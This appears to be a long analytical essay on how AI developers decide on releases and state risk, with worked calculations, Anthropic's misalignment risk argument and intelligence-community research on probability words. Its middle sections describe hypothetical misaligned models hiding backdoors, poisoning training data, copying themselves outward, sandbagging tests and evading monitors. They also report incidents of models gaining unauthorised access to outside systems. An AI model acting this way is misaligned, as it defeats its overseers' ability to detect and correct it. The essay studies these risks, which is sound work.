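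Publishing a fix for a security flaw can also help attackers temporarily, because it shows them where the flaw is. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 per attack, before users had received the updates. Finding flaws faster makes people safer only if the updates also reach them faster.

### Publishing now or waiting

Because publication is irreversible, a developer that expects to learn something important soon has a good reason to wait. Suppose publishing a model would bring $2 billion in benefits, but there is a 30% chance that fine-tuning would make it dangerous, in which case the expected loss is $5 billion. Testing for two more months would reduce the benefits to $1.8 billion.

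| Choice | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Publish now | $2 billion − 0.3 × $5 billion = $0.5 billion |
| Wait, with tests that always reveal the danger | 0.7 × $1.8 billion = $1.26 billion |
| Wait, with tests that reveal it half the time | $0.78 billion |
| Wait and learn nothing | $0.3 billion |

Publishing now passes the test, but waiting is better even if testing misses half the dangerous cases. The advantage comes entirely from the chance to cancel the release. A developer that would publish whatever it found loses $0.2 billion by waiting, unless defenders use the time to prepare. A company that runs the model on its own servers is in a better position because it can offer access now, learn from real use and withdraw the model if necessary.

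Z.ai and Moonshot each announced a model some time before publishing its weights. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access. It acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified the model after release. Since users can remove the safeguards, giving defenders early access was probably more valuable than the safeguard work. A delay whose length is fixed in advance also looks more like a head start for defenders than a test the model could fail.

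Moonshot offered access to K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes released their assessment on 23 July, which left only four days for anyone to check the work or act on it. They found K3 well below the best closed models in cybersecurity, which supported publishing the weights, but also found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

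### What developers publish with the weights

GLM-5.3's page on Hugging Face contains detailed benchmark results, including three cybersecurity tests, but no assessment of how people might misuse the model. Z.ai does acknowledge on the page that its forecast was wrong, writing that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected." It doesn't give the forecast, so readers can't tell how wrong it was.

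The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. SaferAI found that the model refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it received. CAISI separately rated the model's safeguards as mixed. They blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of American models, but might resist jailbreaks better than those of other Chinese open models.

In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek acknowledged that people could fine-tune away the safeguards of its R1 model. It rated the model's safety as moderate on its own and higher when combined with a separate system for controlling risky requests. Someone who downloads the weights doesn't have to run that system, so the moderate rating is more relevant, though it describes the model before an attacker modifies it.

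Outsiders have supplied some of the missing evidence. CAISI has issued five reports on Chinese open models since January 2025, according to Just Security. Such reports can show what a model does in tests, but outsiders don't know what its developer expected from fine-tuning or rival releases, or whether any result would have stopped publication. American rules don't currently fill this gap, and the government's voluntary framework for reviewing leading models has reportedly left out open ones so far.

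### "Others will release it anyway"

The argument from marginal risk can justify every release in turn. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, each expects the other to publish within a month, and each calculates that publishing adds a 0.25% chance of disaster. If both held back and nobody else could match them for three years, they would avoid a 9% risk. Each company's calculation can be correct and still leave out most of the harm the two cause together.

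A series of small steps can have the same effect. The table shows five open models from Chinese developers on Epoch AI's capability index.

| Model | Released | Score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 |
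| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

Each model's interval overlaps with the previous model's, so every developer after the first could have said that its model was not clearly better than what people could already download. But the first and last models' intervals do not overlap. The total gain is 9.4 points, more than the average gap of eight points between open and closed models, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index measures general ability rather than danger, but dangerous abilities could build up in the same way.

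Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem in their own study and recommended that developers consider absolute as well as marginal risk, so that a series of releases doesn't gradually make very dangerous models available to everyone. A developer with an absolute limit would stop at a certain level of danger even if a rival had already reached it.

Defenders of marginal risk can reasonably reply that if a rival will publish next month regardless, a company that holds back alone prevents only a month of harm. But the company then has to forecast what the rival would do if the company held back. Its own decision may affect the rival's, because publishing pressures competitors to respond and gives them a model to build on. A government with authority over both companies has even less reason to accept the argument, because it can stop both releases.

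## How separate forecasts become one published verdict

A developer that has forecast its model's capabilities, the uplift, the failures of its safeguards and its rivals' releases still has to combine these forecasts into one judgement. In August 2026, Anthropic published an unusually explicit attempt to do this for misalignment risk in Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. It divided the risk into parts, made a separate argument about each and concluded that the total risk was "low".

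Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles the company has written for Claude. The computation must also be able to influence what the model does. Honest mistakes and sloppy code don't count. The argument covers eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model undermining safety research, hiding backdoors in code for later models to use, poisoning later models' training data, or copying itself to computers outside the company.

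### The parts of the August argument

Anthropic treats misalignment as known if it has reason to think that it exists. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it appears across a wide range of inputs, so that training or testing would probably reveal it. It is context-dependent if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The risk from each type is

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents,

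and the three risks add up to the total for the eight pathways. Thezvi accepts that this is true by definition but doubts that it is useful, because nobody knows how to measure the parts. Anthropic's claims fill them with words.

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
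| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with probability | Low |

The last two risks in the total are harm through pathways not on the list and deliberately engineered misalignment. Anthropic argues that its list is sufficient, and it rates the risk of engineered misalignment as "low".

Readers can't multiply "very low" by "somewhat low", so to check the total they have to supply their own numbers. The table below shows the calculation with two sets of invented figures. "Harm" means the chance that the misalignment would cause a catastrophe within a year if nobody stopped it.

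| Type of misalignment | Lower reading | Higher reading |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% × 0.01% × 10% = 0.001% | 100% × 1% × 30% = 0.3% |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.1% × 10% × 30% = 0.003% | 5% × 50% × 50% = 1.25% |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 0.01% × 10% = 0.001% | 1% × 30% = 0.3% |
| Total | 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000 | 1.85%, or 1 in 54 |

Both readings are defensible, because "very low" can mean 0.1% or 5%, but their totals differ by a factor of 370. The lower total is within the earlier ceiling of one in 8,000, while the higher one is almost 150 times that ceiling.

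In both columns, most of the risk comes from unknown pervasive misalignment. This is also the type whose harm Anthropic did not rate.

### Claims that fail together

Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. In tests, the models were bad at reasoning without writing the reasoning down, leaving things out of what they wrote, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave. If models can't hide misalignment, then finding little of it is good evidence that there is little to find. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the first claim were false.

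Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 5% chance that the models do have strong covert capabilities.

| | Chance of unknown pervasive misalignment | Share of harm not prevented |
|---|---|---|
| No strong covert capabilities (95%) | 0.1% | 30% |
| Strong covert capabilities (5%) | 10% | 90% |
| Average | 0.6% | 33% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.2%. But the high values occur together, so the right calculation is

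0.95 × 0.1% × 30% + 0.05 × 10% × 90% ≈ 0.48%,

which is more than twice as much. About 94% of this comes from the scenario with a 5% chance. The most important number in the whole argument may therefore be the probability that the first claim is false, and Anthropic gives only the word "unlikely".

Anthropic's formula still works if each factor is conditional on the ones before it. The last factor then has to be the share of harm that nobody prevents given that pervasive misalignment exists and nobody has noticed it. In the example, that share is 80%, not 33%. Thezvi makes the same objection when he rejects the claim that Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to mitigate such harm, arguing that pervasive misalignment that has escaped detection has probably escaped mitigation too.

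Dependence doesn't cause this problem when Anthropic adds up the three types, because expected harms add correctly whether or not they are related. But it makes the total more uncertain, because a single mistake about covert capabilities would raise all three at once.

### Methods for combining forecasts

Engineers who assess nuclear and chemical plants have dealt with these problems for decades. They use fault trees, which start from an accident and work backwards through the failures that could cause it. If an accident requires two safeguards to fail and each fails 10% of the time, both will fail 1% of the time if the failures are independent. If a fifth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause, both will fail about 2.6% of the time. Shared causes are common in practice. For example, one setting switched off both the blocking and the logging of Anthropic's biological filters.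 If any one of several failures is enough to cause the accident, their probabilities roughly add up, so eight pathways with a 0.1% chance each give a total of almost 0.8%.

An event tree starts from a first event and assigns a probability to each thing that could happen next. Anthropic's argument that it could stop most known or context-dependent misalignment inside the company is close to an event tree without numbers. A misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of them would probably happen where Anthropic was monitoring, Anthropic would probably detect at least one, and it would then probably prevent the harm. If "probably" means 80% each time, all four steps hold only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. For all four to hold 70% of the time, each would need a probability of about 91%. The real chance of stopping the model is higher than the chance that all four steps hold, because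 Anthropic might catch even a single attempt.

The detection step also assumes that the attempts are spread out. If a model makes ten attempts and Anthropic has an independent 20% chance of catching each, it catches at least one 89% of the time. If all ten happen in one place, and there is a 20% chance that Anthropic monitors that place, the chance of catching at least one is 20%. Real incidents have clustered like this. The four cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems all came from one partner's tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a batch containing the fourth case. That case dated from January, and Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

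Righetti's method of drawing each factor many times from a range is called Monte Carlo simulation. For unknown pervasive misalignment, combining the extremes of the two readings above gives a result between 0.003% and 1.25%. If each factor's two figures mark the ends of a 90% interval, and the factors vary independently and follow lognormal distributions, the 90% interval for the result is narrower, about 0.007% to 0.5%, because the factors are rarely all high or all low at once. But if covert capabilities push them all up together, the interval is as wide as the first range. A simulation that ignores dependence will therefore understate the developer's uncertainty.

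A Bayesian network represents dependence between variables directly, using a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence which others and a probability for each variable given its causes. The calculation with the 5% chance of covert capabilities was a very small Bayesian network, with arrows from covert capabilities to both undetected misalignment and failed mitigation.

Such a network also shows how much a test result should change the estimate. Suppose a model without strong covert capabilities looks clean in a test 99% of the time, and a model that has them looks clean 80% of the time because it can hide them. A clean result then lowers the 5% only to

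(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 4.1%.

If a model with these capabilities passed the test only 10% of the time, the probability would fall to about 0.5%. A developer that reports a clean test without estimating how often a deceptive model would pass it omits the most important information.

All these methods need inputs, which have to come from experts because nobody has failure statistics for most of these quantities. In structured elicitation, the experts typically answer precisely worded questions alone, compare their reasons, and then revise their answers alone. Some versions give more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers. The choice of average also affects the result. If three experts say 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, the ordinary average is 0.37% and the geometric mean is 0.1%.

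### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating after the cybersecurity incidents to reflect uncertainty, but added that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", according to The Next Web. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review the draft with access to internal messages, documents and code. According to the published review, senior people argued both for and against the change.

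Thezvi thinks the overall risk could not have been rated "very low", because Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low" and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. He leans towards calling the overall risk "medium". He also notes that nobody has strictly defined these terms, so it is hard to tell how much he and Anthropic disagree.

The risk labels had already caused confusion. In April, Anthropic described the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models", without saying how much higher. In the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) at first called alignment risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body. On 25 June it corrected the summary to "very low". Seven weeks later, the August report rated the risk from misalignment as "low".

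A developer can consistently keep its argument and still raise its risk estimate, but its statement has to separate the risk if the argument is right from the chance that the argument is wrong. Using its own figures instead of these invented ones, Anthropic could have written something like "The chance of a catastrophe is 0.005% a year if our argument is right and 0.5% a year if it is wrong. We were 99% sure of the argument before the incidents and are 95% sure now."

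| | Calculation | Annual chance |
|---|---|---|
| Before the incidents | 0.99 × 0.005% + 0.01 × 0.5% | about 0.01% |
| After the incidents | 0.95 × 0.005% + 0.05 × 0.5% | about 0.03% |

The estimate triples and rises above the ceiling of 0.0125%, although the argument stays the same, so a four-point drop in confidence could reverse a decision. Senior staff who disagreed about the rating could have said whether they disagreed about the 95%, the 0.5% or something else.

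### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case also needs to separate the claim that a risk is small from confidence in that claim. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 as the first safety case on misalignment from a leading developer. The report took six months and required information from hundreds of people. For each pathway, Anthropic (2025) set out how much reassurance each kind of evidence gave.

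In a safety case, the developer usually lists the reasons to doubt each claim, answers those it can and describes how much doubt remains. This works well for finding gaps but leaves the size of the remaining doubt vague. In its review of the pilot, METR (2025) suggested that Opus 4 could be doing significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not reveal. It considered this unlikely, and wrote that the disagreement "slightly reduced our confidence in the bottom line". A fall from 98% to 96% would fit that description and would double the chance that the bottom line is wrong.

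Small doubts matter a lot when the claimed risk is tiny. Suppose a developer is 99% sure that the annual chance of a disaster is below one in ten million, but can't estimate the chance if that claim is wrong. In the worst case, a wrong claim means disaster is certain, so the overall probability is about 1%. To bring that worst case close to one in ten million, the developer would have to be at least 99.99999% sure of its argument, and nobody can honestly be that sure about an AI model's hidden aims.

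A safety case can be stronger if it argues separately that a model is incapable of serious harm, that it is not inclined to cause any, and that the developer would stop it. If these arguments were independent and each had a 10% chance of failing, all three would fail only once in a thousand times. But they are not independent, since a model with strong covert capabilities could deliberately do badly on capability tests, look well behaved and evade the monitors. Bowman reports that this three-part approach proved inadequate for current models, which could already do "a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring.

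Outside review can raise confidence, depending on what the reviewers get to see. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check whether the conclusions followed from the evidence as Anthropic described it, but not whether the description was complete. Mythos 5 had wider access and described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5's criticisms were fair but published without addressing them in more detail. If the claims had come with probabilities, readers could have seen whether the criticisms changed any of those probabilities.

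### A tolerable probability per year

Turning a risk estimate into a decision requires a limit to compare it with. One proposal is to set a risk tolerance in advance, as a maximum yearly probability of a harm of a given size. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, has proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. If the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be one in 100,000 a year for 1,000 deaths. Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case uses an illustrative limit of one in ten million for 1,000 or more deaths, which is a hundred times stricter.

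A risk tolerance separates a question of values from a question of fact. A government can decide how much risk the public should bear, and a developer then has to show that its models stay below that limit. The limit has to cover all developers' models together, because otherwise each release could add that much risk again. If society accepts a one-in-100,000 risk a year, and ten developers each pose four separate threats, dividing the risk equally leaves each threat a limit of one in four million a year.

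The main objection is that nobody could tell whether a developer had met such a limit. By a standard statistical rule, *n* years without a disaster rule out only annual probabilities above about 3/*n*, so confirming one in ten million from experience would take about 30 million years without a disaster. Nuclear engineers partly solve the same problem by using records to estimate how often pumps and valves fail, then combining those rates in a fault tree. AI developers have very few such records, so for now, whether a developer appeared to meet a limit of one in ten million would depend mostly on how low it was willing to set its estimates. A looser limit, such as one in 1,000, would be easier to apply honestly, because the evidence could plausibly show that a developer had exceeded it.

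### Absolute and marginal verdicts

The developer also has to decide whether to compare the model's absolute risk or its marginal risk with the limit. Suppose there is a 1% chance a year that somebody causes a disaster with the model's help, but nine times out of ten they would have managed it with a rival's model instead. The absolute risk is 1% and the marginal risk is 0.1%. With a limit of 0.5%, the release fails on absolute risk but passes on marginal risk, although nobody disagrees about the facts. The marginal risk can be negative if a new model draws users away from a more dangerous one.

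Thezvi approves of the August report for covering both, but a reader who sees only "low" can't tell which one it describes.

The discount for rivals' models is also harder to justify for misalignment than for misuse. A terrorist can switch to another company's model, but another company's model doesn't normally sabotage Anthropic's research. Anthropic could still argue that if it stopped, less careful companies would do more of the world's AI work with their own models. That argument is a forecast about competitors' behaviour, so it needs its own probability.

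### When a number would be invented

The best argument for using words instead of numbers is that numbers would imply knowledge that nobody has. In August, Anthropic still had no consensus on the probabilities for automated research. People who can't agree whether a risk is 0.1% or 1% may still agree to call it "low". People also often repeat a published figure without its caveats. And a developer that knows the limit can adjust five uncertain factors until their product falls just below it.

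These dangers are real, but most of them also arise when developers describe risk in words instead of numbers. A developer can choose "somewhat low" over "moderate" as easily as it can choose a convenient number, and the choice of word is harder to catch, partly because people attach very different probabilities to the same words. Two people can agree that a risk is "low" while their probabilities differ tenfold, enough to change the decision.

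A numerical range can also express uncertainty. If the misalignment risk could be anywhere from 0.005% to 1.85%, as in the two readings above, then the argument does not establish that the risk is below one in 8,000 (0.0125%). Readers could see this from a published range, but not from the word "low".

The objection is strongest where nobody has defined the event. An estimate of the harm from "unknown pervasive misalignment" would be close to meaningless, because the harm depends on which misalignment occurs, in which systems and over how many years. The developer first has to say what would count, for instance a model secretly altering the results of a safety study that Anthropic then relies on for a release. Experts who disagreed about the probability would then know they were disagreeing about the same event.

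## What intelligence agencies learned from putting numbers on judgements

Intelligence analysts have to tell governments how likely an invasion is, or whether a foreign state is building a weapon, usually on incomplete evidence. They have argued since the early 1950s about whether to express these judgements in words or numbers. Researchers have tested how readers interpret such statements and how accurate the judgements are, but they have done much less to test whether numbers lead to better decisions.

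### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951, an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. As Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was surprised, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

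Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. They had worked on the text together without noticing that some of them thought an attack unlikely while others expected one. If each had written down a number, they would have discovered the disagreement before publication. A follow-up estimate that year used the same phrase.

Kent and his colleague Max Foster drew up a chart that tied five phrases to numbers, from "almost certain" at about 93% down to "almost certainly not" at about 7%. They reserved the word "possible" for events that analysts could not assign odds to. Even Kent found the system hard to follow exactly. The chart put "probably not" at about 30%, but in his note to readers he put "unlikely", which he treated as a synonym, at about 25%.

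Colleagues whom Kent called the "poets" objected that artificial definitions gave language a false precision. They also thought that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully an analyst chose the words, which Kent admitted was true. He gave up on a fixed vocabulary, partly because nobody could tell the director of the CIA that the phrase he had just written into an estimate was forbidden. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a survey from the same period that found general agreement about "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

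In January 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried putting percentages into two of its main product lines, partly because the White House was dissatisfied with the intelligence it was getting, according to a CIA article. But analysts still normally expressed uncertainty in words. The National Intelligence University notes that the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which turned out to be badly wrong, used language about confidence without explaining it. In 2004, Congress required evaluations of whether intelligence reports expressed uncertainty properly.

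### Official definitions

Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires American intelligence analysts to express likelihood with one of seven terms or its listed synonym, each with a numerical range. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, issued the directive. Britain's Defence Intelligence had its own scale in 2015, as Ho, Budescu and colleagues report in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*.

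| Term | United States | Britain, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | 1–5% | Below 10% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | No separate term |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 15–20% |
| Realistic possibility | Not used | 25–50% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Not used |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–70% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 75–85% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Above 90% |

The United States and Britain share a great deal of intelligence, but an American analyst who thought an event had a 40% chance would call it "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds more like a reason to prepare. Ho and colleagues note that neither country based its scale of probability terms on systematic research into how people understand them.

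A more serious limitation for an AI developer is that the American scale starts at 1%. In the earlier example with a $2 billion benefit and a $100 billion loss, the ceiling on added risk was 2%, so "remote" would cover both acceptable and unacceptable releases. For a $16 trillion loss, the ceiling was one in 8,000, which is one-eightieth of the lowest number on the scale. A developer could use these seven terms to forecast whether hackers will get around a filter within three months, but not to describe the chance of a pandemic.

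The directive also separates the likelihood of an event from confidence in the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. An analyst can have high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but low confidence that a government has a 50% chance of falling. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may confuse the two. Readers could do so with Anthropic's February verdict of "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". They could take "substantial uncertainty" to mean that the risk may be higher than "low", or only that the evidence is thin.

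Somebody who has to make a decision still needs one probability. *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate* (Jackisch, 2026) proposes that the analyst start from the base rate, estimate the probability from the details of the case, and then use confidence to decide how far to move from the first figure towards the second. In a simple version, if the base rate is 5%, the analyst estimates 25% from the details, and their confidence justifies moving halfway, the answer is 15%. The choice of halfway is a judgement, but readers can see it and dispute it.

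### What readers make of the words

Official definitions help only if readers use them. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested whether they do by showing 924 members of the public eight statements from American intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". For each statement, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the writer meant. Some saw only the words, while others could also see the official ranges, shown in one of three formats.

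| Where the official range appeared | Average overlap with it | Best estimates inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a pop-up over the word | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Overlap here means the part that two ranges share, divided by the whole span they cover. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover, an overlap of 53%.

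The table and the pop-up helped little because people mostly ignored them. Only 47% of those with the link clicked on it, and those who did opened it for an average of two of the eight statements. If a developer defines "very low" in an appendix or a separate policy, most readers will probably not look it up.

This measure of overlap penalizes narrow answers. Someone who reads an official range of 40–60% as 45–55% scores only 50%, although the whole answer lies inside the official range. When a re-analysis of the same data counted such answers as full agreement, scores rose in every format, but the differences between the formats remained. A more basic objection is that people who saw the range in brackets had the answer in front of them, so for them the experiment was close to a reading test. Still, words alone failed to convey the official ranges, and nearly a fifth of the best estimates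 fell outside the range even when the numbers were on the page.

A later experiment tested whether a probability word adds anything when the number is also given. It used NATO's scale, on which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%. The analysis covered 1,202 people in Canada and the United States. They read a scenario involving 1,000 displaced civilians, with a forecast that half would survive or that half would die. The forecast gave the probability as a word, a range or both.

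People who saw only a word could barely tell "unlikely" from "likely". Their median estimate for each was at or very near 50%, even though about half of them had just seen the full scale with its numbers. People who saw a numerical range told the two apart much better, and they did equally well with or without the word.

The medians partly reflect a group who answered exactly 50%. Excluding these people, the medians for both words fell inside NATO's ranges, though people who saw only words still gave less extreme answers than people who saw only numbers. About 11% of the word-only group gave 50% as their best estimate with no range around it, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. These people may not think of "likely" as a quantity. The forecast may also have prompted some of the 50% answers, because it was about *half* of the civilians.

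But the same confusion appeared in a study with no such cue. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) told people that a company's stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially and asked what percentage the word stood for. The average answer was 48%, compared with 63% for "likely". Participants in Wintle and colleagues' study put "unlikely" much lower, at 22% to 29% on average, so how badly a word conveys a probability depends on the reader and the subject.

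Agencies could instead change the definitions to match what people already think the words mean. Ho and colleagues tried this with statements from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines "very likely" as above 90%. They derived new ranges from American readers' interpretations and tested them on answers from British and Australian readers. The share of best estimates inside the right range rose from about a quarter to between 41% and 50%, which is a real improvement but still leaves at least half outside it.

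Brackets also create a smaller problem, because readers can easily mistake the range for the analyst's own uncertainty. In "unlikely (20–45%)", the range defines the word "unlikely" and is the same for every event the word describes. An analyst who thinks the probability is 30%, and would be surprised if better evidence moved it outside 25–35%, would tell the reader more by writing both the estimate and that range.

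### Calculating with probabilities

Readers of a release document may also need to combine its forecasts, for instance by multiplying the chance that a filter fails by the chance that someone exploits the failure. In *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments in which 783 people, including some intelligence analysts, averaged and multiplied sets of four probabilities. People were more accurate and more consistent with single numbers than with words, partly because those given numbers were more likely to do the calculation in their heads instead of guessing.

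In the last experiment, people who saw probability ranges such as "0.70 to 0.80" did no better than people who saw words. This makes sense because ranges are harder to combine. If each of four steps has a 75% chance of success, all four succeed 32% of the time. If each step has a range of 70–80%, the reader has to multiply twice, getting 24% and 41%, and then decide how to interpret the gap.

A range expresses a developer's uncertainty more honestly than a single figure, but the developer can publish both. For example, it could give a best estimate of 2% with a 90% credible interval of 0.5% to 6%, so that readers have a number to calculate with and can see how uncertain it is.

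### Hidden advice

Words for probability also imply recommendations. In two experiments by Collins and Mandel, with 859 participants in total, a financial adviser used either a word or a percentage to forecast whether a stock would rise substantially. Participants learned whether the stock had risen, then rated the adviser's credibility.

When the adviser gave the stock a low chance of rising and it rose, the adviser lost less credibility with a percentage than with the word "unlikely". When the stock fell, the adviser gained more credibility with "unlikely" than with a percentage. When the adviser gave a high chance, the wording made no difference. Participants apparently took "unlikely" as advice not to buy, and rewarded or punished the adviser for it. "About a 25% chance" was clearer as a probability but much less clear as advice.

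Some advocates of numbers argue that they protect a forecaster's reputation. On this evidence, they do so only when an event the forecaster considered improbable happens. A developer should worry about that case, but the rest of the time its communications staff may prefer words, because "very low risk" sounds like permission to go ahead and "a 0.5% chance of catastrophe" does not. Collins and Mandel suggest separating the forecast, which would use numbers, from the recommendation, which would be argued openly.

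Wording can greatly affect people's choices. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it had "some possibility" of being effective than when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", even though another group had assigned the same probabilities to both phrases.

### Whether the judgements deserve numbers

Stating a bad judgement clearly doesn't make it any better. If analysts can't tell a 60% chance from an 80% chance, percentages will only make their reports look more scientific than they are.

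The most encouraging evidence comes from Canada, where *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (David Mandel and Alan Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from the Middle East division of the government's intelligence secretariat. The analysts were very good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Their main fault was underconfidence. Events they called probable happened more often than their probabilities implied.

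Wintle and colleagues report Barnes's account of a trial he ran in his unit from 2004 to 2011, in which analysts wrote a number out of ten beside their words, such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff resisted at first, especially when it came to percentages, because they feared readers would think someone had measured or calculated the figures. They got used to the numbers, and Barnes thought the practice made people pay more attention to the judgements. The trial shows that a working agency can use numbers for years, but it can't show that they made the forecasts more accurate, because it had no comparison group and Barnes was promoting the numbers.

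Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, got very different results in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025). He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners who were studying at four defence colleges. Each survey asked for the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most statements were about the present, and some were forecasts. The participants made 63,130 judgements in total.

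| Probability stated | True, officials | True, Good Judgment Project | True, online respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | | |
| 80% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| 90% | 57% | | |
| 95% | 62% | 85% | 55% |

The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament for volunteers, used different questions, so that comparison is loose. The online respondents took the same survey as one group of officials and did about equally well, which suggests that a career in national security had not taught the officials to judge how much they knew.

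When officials answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of participants did worse than the 0.250 that comes from always answering 50%. Officials did have some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Someone who says 90% about statements that are true 57% of the time has an expected score of 0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81 ≈ 0.354. Saying 57% instead would have given a score of about 0.245.

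Developers should be particularly careful about claiming certainty. A claim that a model cannot do something, or that a filter blocked every request, implies a probability of 0% or 100%. When the officials felt certain, they were still wrong a quarter of the time, so their certainty was poor evidence that they were right. The error rate may be different for claims about AI models, because developers can run tests, whereas the officials were answering from memory.

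### How the wording shifted the answers

Friedman also found that officials were too ready to believe the statements he gave them. In some groups, he gave half the officials one version of a question, such as whether ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and the other half the opposite version. The two average probabilities should add up to about 100%, but the total averaged 110% and was above 100% for 244 of the 280 questions.

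An AI company that asks its staff "How likely is it that our safeguards will hold?" may therefore get a more reassuring answer than one that asks "How likely is it that they will fail?" If the ten extra points are split equally between the two questions, staff who on balance give the safeguards a 90% chance of holding will answer 95% to the first and 15% to the second. The first answer implies a 5% chance of failure, a third of what the second implies. A company can put each question to different staff and check whether the answers add up to about 100%. Anthropic could easily have checked its February staff survey this way.

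### Two minutes of training

Before the survey, Friedman gave a random group of 689 officials a short text explaining that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all of them would have scored better with less extreme answers. Reading it took two minutes on average. The group's Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who did not see the text.

That is a good result for two minutes of training, but the trained officials still did worse on average than if they had answered 50% to every question. Almost all of the improvement came from greater caution. The officials learned nothing about world affairs from the text, and Friedman could not test whether the effect lasted because each person took only one survey.

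Greater caution helps only people who are overconfident. If an analyst gives 80% to events that happen 95% of the time, the expected Brier score is 0.07. If the analyst follows Friedman's advice and drops to 70%, the score worsens to 0.11. The Canadian analysts might well have become less accurate after the same two minutes of advice.

### Why one group was too cautious and the other too sure

The Canadian forecasts came from finished reports by analysts who followed the region for a living and had time to look things up. They could mostly choose what to forecast, and people tend to write about questions on which they have something to say. The officials had to answer the survey questions they were given, quickly and without looking anything up. Friedman describes his results as measuring intuition, which is one part of a finished judgement.

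Question difficulty also matters because people usually don't lower their confidence enough when questions get harder. A hard set of questions therefore makes them look overconfident, while an easy set can make the same people look too cautious. The incentives also differed. An analyst whose bold forecast fails may have to explain it to a minister, whereas the survey respondents' careers didn't depend on their answers.

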